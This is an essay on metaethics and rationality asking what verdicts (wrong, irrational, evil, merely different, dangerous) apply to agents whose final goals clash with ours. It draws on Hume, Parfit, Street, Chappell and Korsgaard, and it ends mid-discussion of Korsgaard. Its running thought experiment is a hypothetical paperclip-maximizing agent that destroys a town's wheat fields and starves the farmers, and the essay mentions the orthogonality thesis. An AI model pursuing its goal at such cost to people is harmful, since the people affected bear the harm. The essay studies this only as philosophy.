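# How to judge agents whose final goals conflict with one's own

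## What verdicts are possible when another agent's final goals clash with ours?

In philosophy, an agent is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, a company or possibly a machine. Most conflicts between agents come from different beliefs or from a shortage of something both want. But in some conflicts, one agent wants for its own sake something the other finds terrible or pointless, and philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what one can say against such an agent. Their arguments draw on ethics, on the theory of rationality, which covers when beliefs, intentions and choices are in good order, and on metaethics, which covers what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

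Suppose an agent's only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. It knows how much wheat grows in the fields outside a town, how many people live on that wheat, and that they would starve without it. Its beliefs are consistent, it takes the steps its plans require, and further thought would not change its goal. It now proposes to dig up the fields and build a wire mill.

The farmers may say that the plan is wrong, that the agent is irrational, or that the agent just wants something different. Calling the plan wrong means judging it by a moral standard. Calling the agent irrational means finding a fault in how it thinks or responds to the reasons it has. Saying that it wants something different only compares two sets of goals, which can differ without either side being at fault. A farmer could consistently hold that the plan is monstrous and that the agent has reasoned better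 than anyone in the town. She could also hold that the agent is irrational but that this hardly affects whether it does wrong, just as a thief who reasons badly is still guilty of theft.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, separates what people want only as a means (instrumental goals) from what they want for its own sake (final goals, which he calls "terminal values"). His example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* is a woman who puts her car keys in her pocket so that she can open the car and drive to a supermarket that sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. She no longer wants the keys at hand because they were only a means of getting chocolate, which she still wants.

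He also gives a small model of the difference. A man's sister has pneumonia. The man gives the outcome in which she lives a utility of 1 and the outcome in which she dies a utility of 0, and he believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

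EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The man gives her penicillin because it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If he came to believe that penicillin cut her chances to 0.1, he would fight to keep it from her, though his utilities would be unchanged. In the model, beliefs can change instrumental goals but not final ones. A final goal also need not override all others. He might withhold the drug if her recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, and he would still want her to live for its own sake.

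The model takes the utilities as given, so the calculation works just as well if "one more paperclip exists" replaces "sister lives". Anyone who thinks something is wrong with wanting paperclips above all else therefore needs a standard from outside the model, and most of the dispute is about whether such a standard exists.

### Three kinds of clash

Two people who both want less crime may quarrel over a ban on guns because one expects it to lower crime and the other expects it to raise crime. They disagree about facts, so good enough evidence would end the quarrel. Yudkowsky complains that people in this position "each decide that their debating opponents must be sociopaths". He thinks people can also mistake a clash of values for a clash over facts, and he doubts that the argument over female circumcision is really a factual one about how best to treat women fairly or make them happy. Telling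 the two kinds of dispute apart takes some work, because people rarely know the whole history of their own wants. Even "less crime" is a means to other things, such as lives and happiness, and the opponent of the ban may also care about freedom, either for itself or for what it brings.

People who agree about everything can still clash over a scarce resource. Two mothers each have a child who needs a liver, but the hospital has only one liver. Neither mother has a false belief, and neither thinks the other child's life is worthless.

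The paperclip agent and the farmers are competing for a resource too, but they also disagree about what is worth having. If the agent moved to a barren planet that no one else would ever visit or want, the conflict over land would end, but the agent would still value something the farmers think is pointless. More information about wheat would not resolve that disagreement.

One possible verdict is that a clash of final goals is a pure value difference, meaning that it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts, and that neither side has failed in its reasoning. The second claim needs an argument, because some philosophers think that an agent that cares only about paperclips has already failed to respond to reasons, whatever else it gets right.

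### The verdicts and their tests

| Verdict | Test | The agent that wants the farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the facts | Does its plan rest on a false belief about how things are, leaving morality and value aside? | No, by description |
| Structurally irrational | Do its own attitudes clash, as when it intends an end and refuses the means it believes necessary? | No, by description |
| Substantively irrational | Does it fail to respond to the reasons there are, even if its attitudes fit together? | Disputed |
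| Acting wrongly | Does its act break a moral requirement that applies to it? | Disputed |
| Blameworthy | Is it open to resentment, indignation or similar responses for what it did? | Disputed |
| Evil | Is the wrong extreme, and does it flow from the agent's character, such as a settled wish that others suffer? | Doubtful, since it bears no one malice |
| Insane | Does it lack a capacity that sanity requires, such as knowing what it is doing or recognising moral reasons? | Depends on which capacities count |
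| Merely different | Would the clash survive agreement on the facts, with no failure of reasoning on either side? | Yes, unless it is substantively irrational |
| Dangerous | How likely is it to do harm, and how much? | Yes |

The tests for evil and insanity are the loosest, because philosophers, psychiatrists and courts use these words for different purposes.

The last row differs from the rest because calling an agent dangerous is a forecast, which implies none of the other verdicts. A flood is dangerous, and so is a careful, kind-hearted pilot with a faulty altimeter, but neither is irrational or wicked. Conversely, a man who longs to torture everyone he meets is hardly a danger to anybody if he lies paralysed in a hospital bed. The farmers can therefore be sure that the agent will ruin them even if they haven't yet decided whether it is irrational, wicked or neither.

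### Two ways to be irrational

Structural irrationality is the easier of the two charges to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the case of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he cannot sensibly keep both. The same goes for ends and means. Someone is incoherent if she intends to shop today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, and does not intend to get on her bike. We can see this without knowing her circumstances or having any view about whether her goals are worthwhile. So the farmers and the paperclip agent could run this test on each other and get the same results, even though they agree about so little.

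Substantive irrationality depends on what reasons there are, and philosophers disagree about that. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting brings her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could use better. They find it natural to call her irrational for intending this. If Talia also knows she must keep a running tally to finish the count, but cannot be bothered to keep one, she has a second type of fault, because she does not intend the means to her end. Keeping a tally would fix that incoherence, but the project would still be pointless.

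The paperclip agent looks like Talia keeping her tally, except that Talia presumably has other things she would rather have done with the afternoon, so we can criticise her project by appeal to her own concerns. The paperclip agent has no other concerns, so anyone who calls it substantively irrational has to explain where its reasons to stop come from.

Substantive irrationality also differs from being wrong about the facts. Fogal and Worsnip show this with two versions of an example from Bernard Williams. In the first, a customer orders a gin and tonic, and the barman serves him a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. The customer makes a terrible mistake by drinking it, but nobody would call him irrational. In the second, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and reeks of petrol, yet a man believes it holds gin and tonic and drinks it. He is irrational, even though his action fits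 his belief perfectly. On their account, the reasons that matter for rationality are those that the agent's evidence supports, so facts entirely out of the agent's reach do not count against it.

Some philosophers reject this division of irrationality into two kinds. John Broome uses "rational" only for coherence, so the paperclip agent, which is described as coherent, is rational in his sense. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord instead try to explain incoherence as a special failure to respond to reasons. For example, someone who believes both a claim and its denial must have at least one belief that the evidence does not support. It is unclear how much Broome's restriction matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers who restrict the word do not deny that one's reasons, on balance, support some acts over others. They could still say that the agent has most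 reason to leave the fields alone, but they would not call it irrational for digging them up.

### How the verdicts come apart

An agent can be rational in the structural sense, meaning that its attitudes are coherent, and still have a horrible goal. In Stephen Darwall's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. She is incoherent if she keeps this intention but refuses to use the cleaver. She could restore coherence equally well by using it or by giving up the murder. Darwall's point was that the demand for coherence gives Jo no reason to use the cleaver, so an agent cannot justify a horrible act by first adopting a horrible end.

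A person with admirable goals can also be irrational. A woman who has given up a comfortable career to feed the poor intends to open her soup kitchen on Monday. She knows that to do so she must order the vegetables by Friday, but she does not intend to order them.

A three-year-old who pushes his baby sister off a chair to reach a biscuit is an example of a blameless wrongdoer. He has done something he must not do, and his parents tell him so, but an adult who still resented him a week later would misunderstand what a three-year-old is. Some philosophers would say that a child this young can only do harm, not wrong. That disagreement would not be possible if wrongdoing and blame were the same thing.

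In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (Cogito, 1995), Parfit cites with approval a view he attributes to W. D. Ross, that most people have some desire to do their duty, but a person could know her duty and completely lack that desire. If that is possible, an agent can do wrong without being mistaken about the facts or about morality. Whether the agent would also be irrational is a separate question.

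### What "wrong" might mean

Whether the farmers' charge of wrongdoing can be true for both sides depends on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or thinks. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, compares such truths to the fact that the Earth revolves around the sun. If the farmers call the plan wrong and the paperclip agent denies it, a realist can conclude that one of them is mistaken.

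Moral relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a framework of values. "The plan is wrong" may then be true relative to the farmers' framework and false relative to one built around paperclips. Philosophers disagree about which theories count as relativist. Sharon Street's constructivism, for example, holds that the truth of claims about what an agent ought to do depends on that agent's own attitudes, and *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) classifies it as a kind of relativism.

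Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts, but they can still criticize other people's plans. Kurth explains in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that the expressivist Allan Gibbard can grant that someone's plan makes sense, because it followed advice from a person she trusted, and still insist that the plan is incorrect because she chose a bad adviser. An expressivist farmer can likewise call the wire mill wrong and be sincere. Parfit thought that such theories leave something out. R. M. Hare had held that people use words like "matters" to express concern, and Parfit replied in *Normativity* that the word has another use, which Hare did not understand.

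Error theory rules out the verdict that anyone has acted wrongly. Its defenders hold, in Hopster's summary, that a large class of moral judgements is systematically false or unjustified. An error theorist could still call an agent whose final goals clash with ours dangerous, and check whether its attitudes cohere.

### Four recurring cases

Philosophers and rationalist writers (the online circle around Yudkowsky) return again and again to a few agents, three of them imaginary.

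- Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference cares about his whole future except what happens to him on Tuesdays. He would choose great agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday, which Parfit calls irrational. He harms only himself, so the charge of irrationality stands more or less alone.
- Gibbard's Caligula, modelled on the Roman emperor, wants only to make others suffer as much as possible, and wants it with perfect consistency and full information. Street's name for an agent of this type, with bizarre final goals and no inconsistency, is an "ideally coherent eccentric".
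- The psychopath is the real one. He can often recite the moral rules of his society, and he shows little guilt or concern when he breaks them, which makes him the test case for blame.
- The paperclip maximizer is the agent that wants the farmland. It has no cruelty in it, and perhaps nothing else that people would recognise as a character.

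## Can a final goal be irrational?

The farmers need a standard that a final goal could fail to meet if they are to call the paperclip agent substantively irrational. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that reason supplies no such standard. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that someone who would let the whole world perish to save his finger from a scratch wants nothing "contrary to reason". He held the same of someone who would accept total ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort, and of someone who prefers what he admits is the lesser good for him, so his claim covers imprudence as well as wickedness.

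### Hume's argument

Hume begins with motivation. He holds that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers what causes what, and that neither can move us to act unless we already want something. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt and go to market. Similarly, it does not matter to us that one thing causes another if we care about neither. Hume concludes that reason can direct an impulse but cannot create one. He adds that only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, and infers that reason cannot oppose a desire either. He therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions", using "passion" for both desires and emotions.

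His second argument is about truth, and it bears more directly on whether a goal can be irrational. It has two premises:

1. Only something that represents the world, and so can misrepresent it, can be contrary to reason.
2. A passion represents nothing.

It follows that no passion is contrary to reason. Hume supports the second premise by comparing anger to thirst and to being more than five feet tall. Each is simply a state a man is in, and anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than the other two do. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume extends the claim from passions to volitions and actions, so digging up the wheat would be no more contrary to reason than wanting to dig it up.

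Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable in two loose senses. A man may dread something that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases Hume blames the man's judgement, and he expects the passion to end once the man sees his mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops when he learns that it tastes bad.

Hume's comparison of passions to height is a weak part of his argument. People are usually angry at somebody about something, and wanting more paperclips means wanting the world to be a certain way, so anger and desire do seem to have a content that height lacks. But a follower of Hume can give up the comparison and keep most of the argument. If there are only ten paperclips, an agent that believes there are a million is mistaken, while one that merely wishes there were a million has an unfulfilled wish but has made no error. The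 first premise is harder to defend, because it assumes that only something false can be contrary to reason.

Hume's view supports the farmers no more than it supports the agent. He says that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion that involves no false belief and no ill-chosen means, so reason does not justify a farmer's love for her children either. He also explains why people feel that it does. Some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are usually calm, and we mistake them for reasoning because reasoning is calm too. On this account, a farmer who says that reason itself forbids the wire mill would be reporting a calm passion. This explains where her conviction might come from if Hume is right, but it gives no separate evidence that he is.

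### What decision theory adds

Hume lists false beliefs and ill-chosen means, and he has no complaint against someone whose beliefs are all true but whose preferences clash with one another. Modern decision theory does. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
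- *Transitivity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some gamble between X and Z that it finds exactly as good as getting Y for certain.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, the sum that the man with the sick sister calculated. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences, and the axioms allow it to prefer any outcome to any other.

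Suppose the paperclip agent's utility is the number of paperclips. It prefers 100 paperclips to 40, and 40 to none. A gamble with a 0.4 chance of 100 and a 0.6 chance of none has an expected value of 40, so the agent finds it as good as 40 for certain, which satisfies continuity. If we replace the 100 and the 40 each with an even chance of that number or none, the expected values become 50 and 20, and the agent still prefers the first, as independence requires. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers are ordered.

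*Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) briefly describes the money pump, the usual argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and 10 coins, and it will pay 1 coin to swap what it has for something it prefers.

| Offer | What it then holds | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| Swap A for C | C | 9 |
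| Swap C for B | B | 8 |
| Swap B for A | A | 7 |

After three swaps, each of which it was glad to make, the agent has what it started with and 3 fewer coins. It would be willing to make the same swaps again.

An agent that foresees all three offers will escape this particular pump. It reasons that if it held B it would pay to get A, so swapping C for B would leave it with A, which it likes less than C. It therefore buys C and stops, having paid 1 coin for something it prefers. Defenders of the argument have designed more elaborate series of offers to exploit agents with this foresight. But the agent's preferences conflict even if nobody exploits them. Whichever of the three it has, it would rather have another, so its preferences give it no basis for settling on one. And the 3 coins count as a loss only because the agent wants to keep its money, so the criticism rests on the agent's own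 preferences.

No one can money-pump a consistent paperclip maximizer. If A, B and C are 300, 200 and 100 paperclips, it will never pay to trade more paperclips for fewer, however someone arranges the offers. No one can money-pump Gibbard's Caligula either, provided that he ranks outcomes consistently by how much suffering they contain. The rationalist writers' orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, relies partly on the money-pump test being neutral between final goals.

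### Parfit's case against Hume

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit disputed Hume's first premise, that reasoning is only about what to believe. He argued that there are also reasons for acting, so a desire can be irrational without anything being false, because it gives its owner no reason to act on it. He also thought that the fact that we want something is seldom our reason for acting. My reason for reading a book may be that it is witty, and my reason for helping someone may be that she needs help. If reasons come from what makes a thing worth wanting, a desire for something that is in no respect worth wanting is irrational, and a desire for something worth avoiding is more so.

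Parfit applied this standard sparingly. He exempted pure tastes, so neither the person who loves cold showers nor the one who hates them is irrational. In an example from Thomas Nagel, someone wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea. Parfit did not object to this desire and called it "an excellent whim". Some couples are said to have leapt off precipices at the height of ecstasy so that their lives would end at the best point. Parfit found their wish unusual but not clearly irrational.

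Many philosophers prefer a position between Hume's and Parfit's, on which an agent has most reason to do what would best achieve the things it would want if it knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. Parfit tested this position by imagining a man with a Doomsday Machine who, even under these conditions, prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On the middle position, it would be rational for him to use the machine to avoid a scratch. A defender may answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would have this preference. If that is true by definition, the defender's meaning of "clearly" already includes a judgment about which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, it might be false, and even if it were true, a theory of rationality would still need to explain what is wrong with the preference. The same objections apply to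 the claim that the paperclip agent would drop its goal if it thought a little harder.

Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. On Tuesdays the man minds what is happening to him in the normal way, but he never minds pain that he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would therefore rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar. He prefers the greater pain only because it will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

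Parfit added two less bizarre examples, since a critic may say that the case is too bizarre to teach us anything. One man cares only half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose 3 weeks of pain 13 months from now over 2 weeks 11 months from now, since at half weight the 3 weeks count as a week and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile beyond that. Both attitudes are cruder versions of common ones, such as caring more about the near future or about one's neighbours. Parfit objects that each man draws an arbitrary line based only on when or where the pain occurs, and treats equally bad pains differently on either side of it.

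That objection does not apply to the paperclip maximizer, which values a paperclip the same on Tuesday as on Wednesday, and the same in the next town as next door. To show that it is irrational, Parfit would have to use his more general standard and show that the existence of paperclips is in no respect worth wanting. His tolerance of parsley on the moon makes this harder than it looks. Caligula is a harder case for Hume's side, because suffering seems worth avoiding. Yet in 1984 Parfit left open whether reason requires us to care about others, writing that a complete lack of concern for them, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". So his clearest examples of irrational concern are people whose concern for pain stops at an arbitrary line, not people or machines that never had that concern.

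### The agony argument

Parfit later turned the point about pain into a general argument against subjectivism about reasons. Subjectivists hold, as Wessels puts it in a German discussion of the argument, that only facts about our desires give us reasons to act, typically desires for things we want for their own sake. Parfit (2001) had called theories of this type desire-based and contrasted them with value-based ones. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, sets out the debate that followed. Step by step, the argument runs:

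1. Everyone who faces future agony has a reason now to try to avoid it.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has a reason now to do something only if it would serve what she now wants, or what she would now want if she knew the facts and thought clearly.
3. Someone could know the facts, think clearly and still not care now about her future agony.
4. So if subjectivism is true, that person has no reason now to avoid the agony.
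5. This contradicts the first premise, so subjectivism is false.

The argument is valid, so a subjectivist has to reject one of the first three premises. The third is the hardest to reject because it requires only that such a person be possible, and the Tuesday man seems to be one with regard to his future Tuesdays.

David Sobel rejects the second. He agrees with Parfit that we always have reason to avoid future agony, but he thinks subjectivists can accept this by counting future desires as well as present ones. Being in agony involves wanting it to stop, so anyone who will be in agony will then have a reason to end it. Sobel adds the Reason Transfer Principle, which holds that anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. He compares this with the principle that we should take the means to our ends. Subjectivists accept that principle without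 asking whether an agent cares about it, since it only directs reasons the agent already has.

Shemmer, who is also a subjectivist, thinks this begs the question. Sobel says that following the transfer principle serves one's concerns, but the dispute is about whether my future concerns should count among my concerns now. They don't count just because my future self is still me, since my birthday in ten years will also be mine and I have no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. If the transfer principle is true, he should start helping his future self get rich, though he sees nothing attractive in such a life.

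Street rejects the first premise. If a person really does not care now about her future pain, then on this view the pain gives her no reason now. Shemmer tests the idea on a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff. The hiker says he couldn't care less that he might fall and spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self. Shemmer thinks that both camps simplify what we believe about such people, and that we treat future pain sometimes as a strong reason, sometimes as a weak one and sometimes as no reason at all. He also points out that people often misjudge what they care about. The hiker may care about his future more than he thinks, and if so, he could have reason to follow a settled policy of caution without any principle that future reasons create present ones.

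None of the three replies shows that the paperclip agent has a reason to spare the farmers. Sobel's principle gives the Tuesday man a reason to avoid the agony because he will hate it himself, but the agent will never share the farmers' wish to be rid of their hunger. Shemmer's policies also start from what an agent cares about. Parfit's argument, if it succeeds, establishes only that one's own future agony gives one a reason to avoid it, whatever one wants. By showing that reasons need not come from an agent's desires, it would remove the main obstacle to saying that other people's agony gives one a reason too, but someone would still have to argue for that further claim.

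### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Street defended the Tuesday man himself in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She suspected that he looks irrational mainly because we have not imagined him in enough detail. Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which adds a third reading to the two that Street had distinguished.

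In the first case, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he does not mind the agony he will feel on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he is horrified at what he has arranged. Street remarks that the man's earlier and later selves are at war. It is almost as if a new person took over his body every Tuesday and his selves on other days conspired to make that person suffer. The plan may then seem wrong because it is unfair to someone, which would be a moral fault rather than a failure of rationality.

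In the second reading, he is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, is not troubled by it. If so, it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell agrees that Indy is sensible but denies that he is the man we were asked about. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice one morning that pain no longer bothered him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a difference in what the pain is like, not the date. In the third reading, the man's psychology is the same all week, and he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain *because it is Tuesday's*. If he mistook Tuesday for Wednesday, the pain would be as bad for him as on any other day.

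Chappell then makes Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a machine would give him the complete experience of suffering, if necessary making him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from it. Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays has to pick Tuesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, so his case cannot be used to defend anyone who is. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer looks reasonable.

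The forced choice does show that Indy is a different case. But Parfit wrote that the man minds what happens to him on Tuesdays in the normal way, which fits the first reading better than the third. This makes Parfit's case a less clean test of Hume's view, because a man whose preferences change at midnight can be criticised as inconsistent over time. On Monday he would pay 1 coin to replace a mild operation on Wednesday with an agonizing one on Tuesday. Early on Tuesday he would pay another coin to switch back, leaving him with his original appointment and 2 fewer coins. A follower of Hume who accepts money-pump arguments could criticise him for that without making any claim about how much pain matters. Chappell's case is the better test because his man's preferences never change, so this criticism doesn't apply.

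For that man, though, Chappell appeals only to intuition. He says that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever, and most readers will probably agree. Street would still deny that the man has a reason to choose the milder pain, because he doesn't care about the difference and no amount of thought would change that. She has to accept that he makes no mistake when he chooses torture over discomfort because the torture falls on a Tuesday, and her opponents that he has a reason that could never move him, however much he reflected on what he cares about. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell grants that such agents could be consistent and sincere, and that they would find us just as bizarre for denying what seems obvious to them.

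### Is coherence all that rationality requires?

Parfit's complaint about arbitrary lines also counts against attitudes most people have. Phillips quotes a case from *Reasons and Persons* in which a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Nearly everyone in his place would hope for the first, although it involves far more pain. If the date of a pain is never a reason to mind it less, this preference looks irrational too. Parfit was prepared to accept something like that, and said in the interview with Cogito that he doubted whether we can justify caring more about future pains than past ones. Many other philosophers think the patient's hope is obviously reasonable, and they need to explain why being past is a good reason to mind a pain less while being on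 a Tuesday is not.

One way to criticise the patient without relying on intuitions about pain is to look for incoherence over time. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, imagines Victoria, who counts a past pleasure or pain for a fifth as much as a future one. She has a free hour and can either sunbathe, which is worth 10 to her, or mow the lawn, which causes her discomfort worth −10 but leaves her with a tidy lawn worth 15. Beforehand, mowing scores 5 and sunbathing 10, so she sunbathes. An hour later, the pleasure she had and the discomfort she avoided are both in the past, so each counts for only 2. Mowing would now score 13 and sunbathing 2, so she regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing and likes a tidy lawn as much as before. Dougherty thinks this change of mind is irrational. But Victoria's preferences are coherent at each moment, so the criticism depends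 on requiring them to be coherent over time as well. Someone who thinks preferences may shift as time passes will not accept that requirement.

Phillips questions whether such preferences can be judged rational or irrational. She notes that many decision theorists fault preferences only when they violate some structural constraint, as cyclic ones do. She adds that we can assess a preference only if the agent can picture both options well enough to compare them. If someone asks whether I would rather sit on a round square or stand on a round triangle, I can pick one, but it makes no sense to call my answer rational or irrational. Phillips argues that preferences for pain to be in the past fail conditions of this sort, so they are neither rational nor irrational. This argument would not exempt the paperclip agent's preferences, because the agent can represent a million paperclips.

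It is also doubtful that incoherence is always a fault. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence, by which they mean having inconsistent desires and leaving the conflict unresolved, is sometimes appropriate. For instance, a woman whose father is dying in pain may want him to live longer and also want it to be over, and few would think better of her if she wanted only one of the two. If both wishes are fitting, we are judging them more by how well they suit her situation than by whether they are coherent.

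None of this refutes someone who holds that rationality is just coherence. Fogal and Worsnip's grass-counter shows that we readily call a coherent project irrational, but they can reply that we are then using the word loosely. They have a harder time explaining why we should care about coherence for its own sake. If the answer is that incoherent agents tend to lose things worth having, then coherence matters because of those things, and we still have to ask what is worth having.

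### How much of the dispute is about a word?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed using "irrational" narrowly while keeping Parfit's idea that some desires are bad ones to have. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he suggested reserving the word, in its clearest sense, for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements about what they have reason to do or think. A smoker who judges that she has conclusive reason to quit, but does not intend to, is irrational in this sense. A driver who passes an injured child and sees no reason to stop is not, because driving on does not conflict with his own judgements. He has still failed to see a strong reason to stop, and we may call him callous or badly mistaken about what matters.

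On Scanlon's proposal, whether the Tuesday man is irrational depends on whether his indifference matches his own judgement. If he sincerely judges that agony on a Tuesday gives him nothing to worry about, he is not irrational, though we can still say that he is wrong about his reasons. If he judges that the day makes no difference but still cannot bring himself to care, he is irrational, even if he books the same operation as in the first case. The advantage of Scanlon's usage is that people are only called irrational for something they could recognise as a failure. The drawback is that it sounds odd to say that a man who is indifferent to being tortured next Tuesday is not irrational.

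Parfit used "irrational" much more broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, however mild. He said he did this to save words, and compared "irrational" to "wicked", which stands at the far end of a range of moral criticisms. So when Parfit says that the Tuesday man is irrational and someone who follows Scanlon says that the man is only mistaken about his reasons, they may disagree only about the label. Parfit himself wrote that his difference with those followers of Hume who refuse to call desires irrational would be trivial if they agreed that some desires provide no good reasons for acting.

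Parfit and Street still disagree if we drop the word "irrational". Both accept that the man's preferences are coherent and that he knows the facts. Parfit also thinks the awfulness of the pain counts in favour of avoiding it even though the man does not care, and Street denies this. They disagree about whether an agent can have reasons to want something, or not to want it, that do not depend on what the agent already cares about. Philosophers call such reasons external, and those who reject them accept only internal reasons.

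Parfit further argued in the Cogito interview that if there cannot be reasons for caring about things, we ought to conclude that there cannot be reasons for believing things either, and then we might as well give up both philosophy and science. A follower of Hume can answer that a belief is false if the world is not as the belief represents it, and evidence bears on whether it is false, whereas a basic desire cannot be false in this way. That answer blocks the quick inference from desires to beliefs, but it does not quite restore Hume's position. It is a further claim that a person has a reason to believe what her evidence supports, even if she would rather not. If this claim can hold whatever she wants, then reasons that do not depend on our wants are not absurd in general, and the follower of Hume has to explain why there are none for final goals. Kantian philosophers, more ambitiously,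 try to derive reasons for some final goals from what it is to reason or act at all.

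## Does reason require every agent to have moral goals?

Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who acts immorally is in conflict with his own will. If he was right, the farmers could start from things the paperclip agent already accepts and show that it has reason to leave the wheat alone, without having to persuade it that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. Christine Korsgaard made the best-known recent attempt at this kind of argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), a set of lectures on why morality has any authority over us.

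### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard begins with the human ability to step back from a desire. A dog that wants to chase a cat simply chases it, but a person who wants to hit someone can notice the desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire cannot answer that question, so she needs a reason. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that she must then act on some principle she regards as her own. This does not yet make her moral. She might adopt the principle of doing whatever she wants at the moment, or of serving her own interests over her whole life, or of acting only in ways that all rational beings could agree to. Only the last is the moral law, and Korsgaard needs further steps to reach it. In outline, the whole argument runs:

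1. A reflective agent can act on a desire only if it takes the desire to be a reason.
2. It takes a desire to be a reason only if it endorses the desire under a principle it regards as its own.
3. Its principles come from its *practical identity*, a description under which it values itself and finds its life worth living, such as "mother", "doctor" or "Christian".
4. Without some practical identity it would have no reasons and could not act. It needs one because it is a reflective creature, and being such a creature is what Korsgaard means by its humanity.
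5. All its reasons therefore depend on its humanity, so if it acts at all, it must value its own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private, so if its own humanity is a source of reasons for it, other people's humanity is too.
7. It must therefore value everyone's humanity, and this gives it moral obligations.

Suppose a doctor keeps a patient's secret because that is what doctors do. If she asks why being a doctor should matter to her, she may answer that people need some such role to have anything to live by. She is then thinking as a human being and no longer just as a doctor. Korsgaard holds that the doctor cannot then say that it does not matter what human beings do, because that would leave her with no reason to do anything, including practising medicine.

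The fifth step is open to doubt. A singer cannot sing without lungs, but she may value singing for its own sake and her lungs only as a means. Someone might likewise value his ability to reflect only because he needs it to pursue his goals. Korsgaard thinks that humanity is more than a means. Following Kant, she argues that we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. She makes the same point in *Valuing Our Humanity*, where she says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we place on ourselves. But an agent could pursue something without thinking it good absolutely. It might think only that it wants the thing and has decided to get it.

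### Why must your humanity matter to me?

Critics focus on the sixth step, from "my humanity matters to me" to "yours must matter to me". Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth had earlier used consistency to argue for a similar step. If my humanity turns my desires into reasons, yours must turn your desires into reasons too. Korsgaard accepts the usual objection that consistency makes me admit your desires are reasons for you, but does not make them reasons for me. A boxer can agree that his opponent has as much reason to win as he does and still try to knock him out.

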